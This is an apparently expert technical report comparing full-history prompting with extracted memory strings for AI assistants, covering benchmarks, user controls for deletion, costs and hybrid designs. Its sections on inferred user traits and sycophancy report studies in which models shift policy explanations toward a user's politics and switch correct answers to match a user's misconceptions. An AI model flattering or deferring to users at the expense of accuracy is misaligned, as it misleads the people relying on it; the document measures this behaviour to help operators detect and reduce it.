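A full history keeps the words "just for fun" in the prompt. But the model still makes its own guesses about the user on every call, and no settings page lists them. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, producing about 34,000 tokens of conversation per student. They asked two models to describe each student's political views from these conversations. The students rated the description as at least somewhat accurate in 45% of cases for Claude Sonnet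 4 and 71% for GPT-4.1 Mini.

The models' guesses affected other replies. When a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, its explanations of government policy moved towards that student's views by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, compared with cases where it could infer nothing. The students had not asked for this, and they would have had no memory entry to correct.

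To measure the problem in a memory store, an operator can sample a hundred stored memories, follow each one's source pointer to the original message, and count how many the user stated. The rest will be inferences, hypotheticals or facts about someone else. If the assistant uses the full history instead, the operator has to compare its replies to the same question with and without that history.

### Personal details where they do not belong

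Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether assistants bring stored facts into replies that don't need them. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) paired each of 200 questions with 4 to 16 memory strings, including strings from unrelated parts of the user's life. They put every string in the prompt, which they believe is how commercial assistants usually work. A judge model rated how badly irrelevant strings had influenced each reply, and the tested model failed an item if any of its three replies was clearly affected.

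Failure rates across 18 models ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, with a median of 53%. Strings about education and formative experiences intruded most on questions about health.

These rates are much higher than ordinary users would see, because Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that make models fail, and kept those that worked. When they swapped the memories at random between items, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12. The differences between models are more useful. GPT-4o failed only 13% of these items, but it missed or only partly used relevant memories in 53% of the 100 control questions where memory should have helped. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 18% and 2%, so a model can use memory well without bringing it up everywhere.

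*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) scores how well an assistant's replies avoid needless personal references. It has 1,700 questions built from LoCoMo's dialogues, 318 of them on subjects unrelated to the user's interests. On those 318, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory, 77.6 with retrieved passages, 42.7 with the memory system MemOS and 38.0 with another called MemU. The systems returned stored text even when none of it resembled the question, and the models then gave more than twice as much attention to each token of memory as to each token of the question.

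Hu and colleagues also report poor scores for Mem0, but these are hard to interpret because their set-up was probably faulty. Their version of Mem0 answered 6% of LoCoMo's questions correctly, compared with 67% in the Mem0 developers' test.

Neither benchmark tests a full history. Xiang and colleagues tested full histories, using cases such as a user who likes concise writing and now needs a detailed report for a team. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrongly applied the personal preference 17% of the time with the full dialogue, little different from the 15% to 22% with the memory systems. Qwen3-8B did so 25% of the time with the full dialogue, and six of the seven memory systems raised that rate, to as much as 57%.

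Stricter retrieval reduces these intrusions but also blocks useful memories. When Pulipaka and colleagues raised the similarity threshold for adding a memory to the prompt from 0% to 60%, intrusions fell from 50% to none, but failures on the control questions rose from 20% to 97%. Using a separate model to choose the memories was a better compromise, cutting intrusions to 31% while raising control failures from 19% to 27%.

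An operator can test whether an assistant brings up personal information unnecessarily by asking questions that don't need it, such as converting units or explaining a theorem, with and without the memory or history, and counting the replies that mention the user's life. The test should also include questions that do need memory, because a model that ignores all personal information would pass the first set.

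### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Jain and colleagues used the students' real conversations to compare the two ways of giving a model a user's history. They gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic replies without any context and the estimated change with context, in percentage points.

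| Model | No context | With the raw conversations | With a profile extracted from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41 | No significant change | No significant change |

The extracted profile did more harm than the conversations in three of the five models. But the prompt with the profile also included an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the profile's contents. Some of the effect comes from having any long text in the prompt. Unrelated synthetic conversations raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

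*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the text separately from that of the instructions. The researchers generated short conversations in which a user expresses a misconception, then asked a question that the misconception would lead a model to answer wrongly. The model received either the whole conversation or memories of it from Mem0, MemOS or Zep. Among the questions each model had answered correctly without context, the researchers counted how many times it switched to the user's wrong answer.

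GPT-5.2's rate on moral questions was 5.7% with the conversation, 18.1% with Zep, 34.3% with MemOS and 41.2% with Mem0. On science and medicine questions it was 1.1% with the conversation and at most 3.7% with a memory system. The risk seems greatest where the answer is a matter of judgement.

Both extraction and the wording of the prompt contributed to the sycophancy. On the moral questions, the sycophancy rate was 12.6% with the conversation under a plain prompt, 21.4% with the same conversation under the prompt normally used for memories, and 27.7% with extracted memories under the plain prompt. The memories' brevity doesn't explain their higher rate, because prose summaries of the conversations produced less sycophancy at every length the researchers tried.

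The main difference was probably that the memories left out what the assistant had said. When the assistant had challenged the misconception instead of supporting it, Zep's rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7%, but Mem0's fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%. When the user had accepted the correction, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%. Feeding the assistant's messages to Mem0 as if the user had written them cut the rate from 41.0% to 20.3%. It also introduced a new error, in which the extractor recorded the misconception and its correction as one muddled view held by the user.

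Xiang and colleagues found much less advantage for the full history. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74% of their factual questions correctly without memory, 62% with the full dialogue and 56% to 63% with the memory systems. When a user's favourite product conflicted with verified evidence about which one was better, Qwen3-8B reading the full dialogue sided with the user 99% of the time. The results may differ because a transcript can protect against a false belief only if it contains something that contradicts it. Bensal and colleagues' conversations contain an assistant's reply to the misconception, whereas Xiang and colleagues' users mention their beliefs as familiar background.

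Filtering memories for relevance does little to reduce sycophancy, because the user's belief is usually about the subject of the question and so passes as relevant. The model-based filter in Pulipaka and colleagues' test left sycophancy almost unchanged. Telling DeepSeek-V4-Flash to be careful with memory raised the full-dialogue reader's score by about 32 points when memory conflicted with evidence, but it lowered scores on legitimate personalisation by 13 to 21 points. Asking the model "Are you sure?" made results worse on average in all four set-ups that Xiang and colleagues tried.

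User ratings won't reveal whether stored views are swaying an assistant's answers, because people tend to prefer replies that affirm them. An operator needs to ask questions with known answers, first with no context and then with stored views that point to a wrong answer, and measure the share of correct answers that change to match the user's view.

### What users can see, change and delete

The table summarises the controls in the three main assistants. Some vary by plan and region.

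| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| See what it keeps | A summary, which can omit details | Individual topics | An activity log and a memory summary |
| Correct it | Edit the summary or a saved memory, or tell ChatGPT | Edit a topic | Manage the summary and add facts by hand |
| Remove one fact | Delete the memory, the chat, and any file or app connection that holds it | Delete the topic and the chat | Delete every chat that holds it and disconnect the app it came from |
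| Stop using memory | Turn it off; past chats remain | Pause it, which keeps the store, or reset it, which deletes the store | Turn off Keep Activity |

According to OpenAI, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete the memory that ChatGPT saved from it, and deleting the memory leaves the original remark in the chat. The option "Don't mention this again" changes only what ChatGPT brings up and deletes nothing. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. If a user turns memory off and later turns it back on, ChatGPT may build new memories from the chats that remain.

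Resetting Claude's memory, unlike pausing it, permanently deletes the stored memories, including those of separate projects, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork*. To remove one fact, a user should delete both the topic and the chat containing it, since Claude can search old chats on paid plans.

Google explains that to remove a fact that came from a connected app, a user has to both disconnect the app and delete the chats that mention the fact. Otherwise, Gemini may still find it in the app or in a past chat. Users can review and delete their activity, including imported chats, and choose whether Google may use it to improve its AI. But *Which AI assistant?* (Vonk, 2026) found from the help pages that Gemini's memory works only while the user lets Google save that activity, so a user can't keep the memories without also keeping the transcripts.

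Users mostly move memories between assistants by asking a model to write them out. Google's import tool gives users a prompt to paste into the old assistant, and they paste the reply into Gemini. ChatGPT will also list its memories if asked, though OpenAI's memory page doesn't describe an export file. Anthropic supports both import and export. Imports into Claude are experimental and may lose personal details unrelated to work, according to Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*.

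An exported list also includes the old system's guesses. Gaertner (2026) points out in *A Durable Synthesis of You* that such a log contains more of what a system inferred the user meant than of what she said. The new assistant receives the statement about fear of failure without the conversation it came from, so nobody can check it there.

### How much of the past each call exposes

Sending the full history with each call exposes far more user data than sending selected memories. When a user asks about a dashboard, the call also includes everything she has ever said about her health, job and family. If the operator uses a model hosted by another company, that company receives all of it each time. In the Mem0 test described earlier, the selected memories came to about one per cent of the full history.

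However, extraction spreads the data more widely. The extractor still reads every conversation once, and a separate embedding provider, memory vendor and database may each receive a copy of the extracted memories. These short statements can also be more revealing than the original text, because they state directly what a stranger would otherwise have to piece together.

With either approach, an assistant that has tools can pass stored facts outside the conversation. For example, OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may use a remembered location or diet to write a web search. An operator should therefore log the assistant's searches and tool calls as well as its replies.

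### Are strings easier to govern than transcripts?

The case for storing memories as strings is that they are short and can be managed separately. A user could read the average store in the Mem0 test, about 2,800 words, in ten minutes, while the conversations behind it were as long as a novel. She can correct one string without changing the rest, and an operator can set expiry dates or refuse to store a whole category, as Claude does by default with health. These controls are hard to apply to a transcript in which a health remark comes up halfway through a discussion of holiday plans.

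However, the user didn't write the extracted memories, and the list she sees may be incomplete, as ChatGPT's summary can be. Extraction also creates a second record that somebody has to keep consistent with the transcripts. If the assistant uses only transcripts, deleting the only conversation that contains a remark removes the remark from every future prompt.

Merging strings makes deletion harder, as the yoga example shows. Suppose the store holds "attends yoga three times a week, partly for anxiety", which combines remarks from August and November. If the user deletes the August chat because she mentioned her anxiety in it, the software should keep the frequency and drop the reason. It can do so only if it recorded both sources and rewrites the string from the remaining one. If a background process rereads old chats, the software also needs a record of what she deleted, or the process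 may extract it again from another conversation.

Strings are therefore easier to inspect and correct, but it is easier to delete information completely from transcripts. All three big assistants keep both, so their users have to manage both. Strings are easier to govern if the operator shows users every string, keeps a pointer to each source and makes deletion follow those pointers.

An operator can test deletion by planting a distinctive invented fact in a test account, such as a pet's name, and letting the system store it. A tester then deletes the fact using only the instructions given to users. After the promised deadline, the tester asks about the pet in a new chat and searches the transcripts, strings, index and logs for its name.

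## Choosing a design and combining the two

A team can start with the full history in context and save every transcript, because it can extract memory strings from them later but can't rebuild them from the strings. Once the full history costs too much or takes too long, the best-supported replacement in 2026 is a hybrid that searches short, dated memory strings and opens the original conversation when that is needed to answer the question.

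A team can reach its own decision in six steps.

1. Estimate how many tokens a typical user and a heavy user will produce in a month and in a year.
2. List the kinds of recall the product needs, and mark those where a mistake does real harm.
3. Set limits on the cost of a message and on the wait for a reply. Apply both to the first message of the day, when the provider's cache has usually expired.
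4. Drop any design that breaks a limit, and test the others on a sample of real questions.
5. Choose the cheapest design that is accurate enough on the marked kinds of recall.
6. Write down the signs that would reopen the choice.

The estimate in the first step has to be in tokens because conversations vary widely in length. *Memory Makes the Difference* (2026) reports that the longer LongMemEval histories contain 776,000 tokens in about 502 sessions, or roughly 1,500 tokens per session. Wu and colleagues report 1.5 million tokens for the same version. ConvoMem's conversations are about 10,000 tokens each. At these lengths, 150 conversations per user could total anywhere from 230,000 to 1.5 million tokens.

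### Testing the candidates

The sample should come from questions that real users asked about their own past, used with their consent, plus some questions whose answers the users never told the assistant. A few hundred questions are enough to detect a gap of about nine points.

In *ContextFact*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested seven memory systems on LoCoMo questions by giving the reader each system's entire store, with no retrieval. A team can run the same test on its own system. With every store, the reader did worse on single-fact questions than it did with the raw dialogue, because extraction had lost information that better retrieval could not recover. They also gave the reader only the sessions that held the evidence, which raised accuracy over the full history by 4.6 to 17.4 points on questions about dates or several sessions. The full history made the evidence harder to find.

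Four runs on the same questions locate the fault in a team's own system.

| What the reader receives | What a low score points to |
|---|---|
| Only the conversations that hold the answer | The reader |
| The full history | Length, position and distractors |
| Every stored string | Extraction or updating |
| Only the retrieved strings | Retrieval, if the previous run scored well |

The team should compare designs question by question and report each kind of recall separately. In *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026), the two-tier memory beat plain retrieval by 6.8 points on the four LoCoMo categories that researchers usually report. On the fifth, whose questions have no answer in the conversation, it lost by 14.6 points. It did better on 38 of those questions and worse on 103, a weakness that a sample without unanswerable questions would have hidden.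 Over all five categories it led by 2.0 points, which may be due to chance.

### What the 30-conversation rule measures

Pakhomov and colleagues offer a rule of thumb based on their ConvoMem tests. The table adds the cost and wait per reply from *Breaking the Memory Trilemma*, Salesforce's plain-language summary.

| Past conversations | Advice | Cost and wait at the upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 30 | Full history | $0.01, 10 seconds |
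| 30 to 150 | Full history still works, at a growing cost | $0.04, 20 seconds |
| 150 to 300 | Extraction from blocks of conversations, when the user asks | $0.08, 30 seconds or more |
| Over 300 | Retrieval | |

These thresholds are based on cost and response time. Accuracy alone gave no reason to switch, because the full history was more accurate than Mem0 at every length tested. The costs are also for a cheap 2025 model. Salesforce's summary gives the history as 27,000 tokens after 300 conversations, or 90 tokens each, which can't be right for conversations of 80 to 120 messages. That figure is therefore unreliable for converting the thresholds into tokens.

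Cheaper caching raises the thresholds only within a single sitting, while the cache is live. Claude Fable 5.2 can read a 300,000-token history for $0.06 from a live cache, but the same history costs $2.40 uncached. If a team will pay at most 25 cents for the first message of the day, it can send about 31,000 tokens to Fable 5.2 or 62,000 to Claude Opus 5.5. That is ten to twenty-five conversations at LongMemEval's session lengths, so using an expensive model can lower the first threshold. Claude Haiku 5.5 reads 100,000 tokens for a cent, so its threshold depends on whether a small model can handle that much text.

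Stronger readers lose less accuracy in long prompts, which favours the full history, but they also answer better from retrieved text. Huang and colleagues built memories with five models and tested five readers on LoCoMo. Changing the model that built the memory moved accuracy by 0.7 to 1.9 points, while changing the reader moved it by 6.8 to 8.1. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 93.6% with memories written by Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller open model, and 94.0% with its own. A team with a limited budget should therefore spend it on the reader, provided that the extractor is competent. In *Retrieval Beats Cheap Structured Memory*, an 8-billion-parameter extractor was not competent, and the 70-billion-parameter extractor that fixed the problem cost 1.8 times as much as using the full history.

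### Weighing accuracy against cost

Shen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Efficiency Frontier*, propose a formal way to make the choice. They first spread the cost of preparing a memory over the *N* questions that reuse it:

effective tokens = tokens per question + preparation tokens / *N*

They then score each design, with *w* between 0 and 1 expressing how much accuracy matters:

score = *w* × F1 − (1 − *w*) × log(effective tokens)

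F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer, from 0 to 1. The logarithm makes each doubling of tokens count the same at any length. The preferred design for each value of *w* is the one with the highest score, and varying *w* from 0 to 1 shows where the preferred design changes.

One experiment compared full text, compressed text and keyword retrieval on 5,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, with GPT-5.4 mini as the reader. The full text scored 0.82 and used 1,308 tokens. A version that a model had compressed to half the length scored 0.80 and used 584 effective tokens when 100 questions shared it. At a score of 0.78, simple keyword retrieval used the fewest tokens for a single question (566), and a tighter compression used the fewest when 100 questions shared it (424). Only the full text reached the highest scores.

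The weight *w* is hard to interpret. With natural logarithms, the full text scores higher than the half-length compression only if *w* is above about 0.976, because F1 differs by 0.02 between the two while the logarithm of the token count differs by 0.8. A team that chose 0.9 because it cares mostly about accuracy would therefore get the compressed version. Shen and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting the whole range of *w*, but a product team has to pick one design. The formula also leaves out response time, and it counts tokens instead of dollars, so it doesn't reflect cache discounts. The prompts Shen and colleagues used were about a hundredth the length of a month of daily conversation.

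A simpler calculation keeps the useful part. The more accurate design is worth its price if a wrong answer costs more than

extra cost per question / gain in accuracy

In the HotpotQA example, the full text adds 724 tokens, which cost 0.6 cents at Fable 5.2's input price, and gains about two points. Using the full text pays off if a wrong answer costs the company or the user more than about 29 cents. That figure is easier to debate sensibly than a weight of 0.976.

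### Recent conversations in full, strings for the rest

In this hybrid, the prompt holds the last few weeks of conversation word for word, and retrieved strings cover everything older. Pakhomov and colleagues recommend a version of it but did not test it.

The software extracts memories from each conversation soon after it ends, while the transcript is still in the prompt, so that no remark is lost when the transcript is removed. To protect the prompt cache, it removes old transcripts in large batches and puts the retrieved memories last, next to the question. Some memories will repeat or contradict the recent transcripts, so the instructions should tell the model to trust the transcripts where they disagree.

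*CALMem* (2026) describes a system in a working product that combines the live conversation, searchable passages from earlier conversations and stored facts. The system retrieves less as the prompt fills up, and it can also retrieve parts of the current conversation that the software has already compressed.

A variant keeps a directory of older messages in the prompt and lets the model expand the entries it needs. Chen (2026) tested this in *Pull* on 128 conversations of about 100 exchanges each. The directory cut tokens per question by 75% on single-fact questions and 72% on questions that need several facts, with no measurable loss of quality. Building the directory requires no model calls.

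*MARS* (2026) chooses, for each message, both how much history to show and which model should read it. On one benchmark, it kept 98.2% of GPT-4o's full-history score for 14.5% of the generation cost. The loss was larger on a benchmark that tests long exchanges with many instructions, where it solved 58 of 245 tasks and GPT-4o with the full history solved 64.

### Strings that lead back to the transcript

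*JustMem* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links every memory string to the conversation it came from. Each string has a subject, a fact, an event date, a status such as planned or completed, and a type, and averages 19 tokens. A model plans the search for each question in a single call. For a simple fact, the software retrieves ten strings. For a question that needs several facts, the planner also writes up to two rewordings, the software searches with the original question and the rewordings, and a ranking model still picks only ten strings. If the answer probably needs the original wording, the software opens the linked conversation.

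One study compared three reading policies on LongMemEval's 500 questions, with GPT-4.1-mini as the reader, and also tested giving the reader the full history. Fifty-six of the questions are about something the assistant said.

| What the reader received | Accuracy, all questions | Questions about the assistant's words | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings only | 74.4 | 32.1 | 910 |
| Strings and the best-matching conversation, every time | 80.6 | 92.9 | 3,967 |
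| Strings, with the conversation only when needed | 83.4 | 94.6 | 1,155 |
| Full history | 77.2 | | about 112,000 |

Opening the source for every question did worse than opening it selectively, because the extra text distracted the reader on questions it could already answer from the strings. The approach depends on finding the right conversation. The search found it for 53 of the 56 questions about what the assistant had said, and the reader answered all 53 correctly.

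The links also reduce the tokens needed for extraction. Chen and colleagues extract only from the user's messages, since the assistant's messages remain available in the transcript. Building the store took about 53,000 tokens per history, less than half the number needed to read the history once. The Mem0 set-up described earlier used about 245,000 input tokens.

ContextFact adds a second layer to this design. Its extractor groups each fact with its reasons and outcome, even when the user mentioned them at different points in the conversation. The software then builds a record for each person, project or object by rereading the linked source passages. On LongMemEval, facts alone scored 87.6% with 974 tokens per question, facts with these records scored 91.0% with 2,854, and the full history scored 83.2% with 103,726. The records helped most when the evidence was spread over several sessions,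 but on LoCoMo they lowered accuracy on questions that also need general knowledge.

### Extracting after the user asks

A third design waits for a question before extracting anything. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App*, let a model search raw transcripts by keyword. The model gets each match with the two exchanges before and after it, can limit the search to a time period, and doesn't get the same session twice. It takes notes and searches again, up to four times, and then a separate model call answers the question from the notes. The average question took two to three searches and five model calls.

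With GPT-5-mini, this method scored 93.2% on 50 LongMemEval questions, compared with 82.0% for the full history. On 15 questions with much longer histories, it scored 89.3%, compared with 53.3% for the full history. Both samples are tiny. In ablations, allowing only one search cut the score on the longer histories to 68.9%. Replacing keyword search with embedding search did not help, probably because the model could reword its query after a failed search.

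Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Just-In-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research*, store each session whole, file it in folders with short summaries, and train a small model to browse the folders. The model scored 65.2% on LongMemEval with this system and 54.8% without it. Each LoCoMo question took 13.8 seconds, which is tolerable when someone asks what they decided in March but far too long for ordinary chat.

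The systems above that beat full-history prompting on LongMemEval were all tested by their own developers, with small and mid-sized reader models. Their lead may be smaller over the strongest late-2026 models given the same histories.

### Why blocks win with one remark and lose with two

The block method that Pakhomov and colleagues recommend for 150 to 300 conversations also runs when the question is asked, extracting from each block of ten conversations separately. They tested it on questions that depend on a fact the user never connects to the request, as with the broken ankle and the weekend plans. The table gives accuracy in per cent at 300 conversations, with Gemini 2.5 Flash in every role.

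| Remarks needed | Blocks | Full history |
|---|---|---|
| One | 70.8 | 63.5 |
| Two | 57.7 | 65.5 |

With one remark, a single extractor has to find it among ten conversations instead of 300, so there are far fewer distractors. If two remarks are in different blocks, two extractors must both succeed, and neither has access to what the other found. If each kept its remark 70.8% of the time, independently, both remarks would be kept about 50% of the time, which is not far below the measured 57.7%.

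A remark can also look unimportant when it is separated from others. In one ConvoMem example, a user asks for anniversary ideas after mentioning that his wife is pregnant, that they have just moved, and that he works 60-hour weeks. An extractor given only the remark about work has little basis for passing it on. A model given the full history has all three remarks, and its accuracy did not fall when a question required two remarks instead of one.

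A cheaper extractor is safe only for short blocks of conversations. When Flash Lite, the smallest model in the family, extracted from ten conversations at a time and Flash wrote the answers, accuracy was 63.4%, the same as with the full history. When Flash Lite extracted from all 300 conversations in one pass, accuracy on preference questions was only 28.1%, compared with 68.0% when Flash did the extraction and 77.3% with the full history.

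*Retrieval Beats Cheap Structured Memory* also found that combining methods worked better when the evidence was scattered. Only the hybrid of fact slots and keyword search had a score that was not detectably different from using the full history, though a test of 254 questions could have missed a gap of several points.

### A new user with ten chats

At about 3,000 tokens a chat, ten chats come to 30,000 tokens. This user should get the full history, with no extractor.

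On Fable 5.2, sending the full history costs $0.24 for the first message of the day and about half a cent for each later message in the same sitting. Memory strings would cost less than a cent per message. If their accuracy were 17 percentage points lower, as Mem0's was on ConvoMem's shortest histories, the full history would be worth its price for a single message when a wrong answer costs more than about $1.35. That threshold falls below ten cents over a sitting of 20 messages. On Haiku 5.5, it is about two cents even for a single message.

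The software should still save each message with its time stamp and an identifier, so that an extractor added later can link to it. The choice is worth revisiting when the first message of the day costs more than the limit, or when the history approaches a length at which the provider raises its prices.

### A daily companion after a year

The user who talks to the assistant for an hour a day has produced about 1.3 million tokens after a year, and possibly several times more. Her history no longer fits in a million-token window, so the choice is between designs that combine long context with extracted memory. She expects the assistant to know her preferences and circumstances without being told, and she sometimes asks about things from months ago.

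The prompt can hold the last two weeks of conversation in full, about 50,000 tokens, plus retrieved memories from the whole year. With 20 messages in one sitting and 2,000 tokens of retrieved memories per message, Fable 5.2 costs about 90 cents a day before cache fees. Reading a million uncached tokens once would cost $8. Using a small model to extract the memories adds less than a cent a day.

Two weeks of transcripts won't cover the six weeks a broken ankle spends in a cast. Extending the window to six weeks would triple the cost of the first message, so the software should instead send a short list of current circumstances with every prompt. Each item should have an end date, such as "ankle in a cast until mid-January". For questions about the distant past, the model should search the transcripts, as in Li and colleagues' design. The application should show when the model is searching,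 because the reply will take longer.

Users also share many opinions with a companion, and memory strings that record only the user's side made models more likely to echo those opinions. The extractor should therefore record when the assistant disagreed. The team should revisit the design if users often correct the assistant about their own lives, or if searches of old transcripts become so common that the two-week window is clearly too short.

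### A support assistant where a wrong date is costly

A customer writes on Friday 6 November that a replacement arrived last Tuesday and that she has 30 days to return it. It arrived on 3 November, so the deadline is 3 December. If the assistant's memory records the date of the chat as the delivery date, the assistant will calculate a deadline of 6 December, and she could return the item too late.

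Failing to convert expressions like "last year" into dates is a common mistake. It caused 44% of the errors on date questions in *From Retrieval to Reconstruction* (2026). Asked when someone painted a sunrise, the system gave the date of the conversation, which was in 2023, instead of 2022.

Fixed rules should convert dates before the extracting model reads the text. Huang and colleagues found that this scored 3.74 points higher than letting the model convert them, because the model sometimes wrote wrong dates. Their rules add the calendar date and leave the customer's words in place.

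The original words are worth keeping. In *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026), verbatim passages with time stamps scored 50.2% on date questions, compared with 31.2% for extracted items and 14.0% for passages without time stamps. The two-tier memory described earlier did better than passages on date questions by converting dates at extraction, which seems to conflict with this result, but those passages often lacked the date of the conversation. In both studies, the important thing is to keep the date with the text.

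Even with the right dates in the store, a system can choose or combine them badly.

- In 28% of the 50 date errors that *Cognis* (2026) examines, the system favoured a memory because of when it was stored, instead of when the event happened. The ranking should use the event date.
- In *SAGE* (2026), a model had both dates for a question and still counted 25 days instead of 14. Ordinary code should do the subtraction.
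- *Scalaris* (2026), a design for business assistants, gives an outdated fact an end date instead of deleting it, and keeps every message verbatim. An agent can then see which deadline applied when the customer asked.

*Chronos* (2026) combines several of these ideas. It keeps one calendar of extracted events and another of the original exchanges, and reports 92.6% on LongMemEval with GPT-4o. That is slightly higher than the score Wu and colleagues measured when they gave GPT-4o only the evidence, so something besides memory, such as the prompt or the judge, probably contributed to the result.

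The support assistant should use dated strings as an index and open the original message for every question that involves a date. If a wrong date costs $200, each percentage point of accuracy is worth $2 a question, while opening a 4,000-token conversation costs about three cents on Fable 5.2. Sending the full history would also be affordable, but it scored 77.4% on LongMemEval's date questions, compared with 88.7% for ContextFact.

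At 88.7% accuracy, about one date in nine is still wrong, so the assistant should quote the customer's message with its date and ask her to confirm before it books, cancels or refuses anything. Each correction she makes can be used as a test question in the next review of the design.
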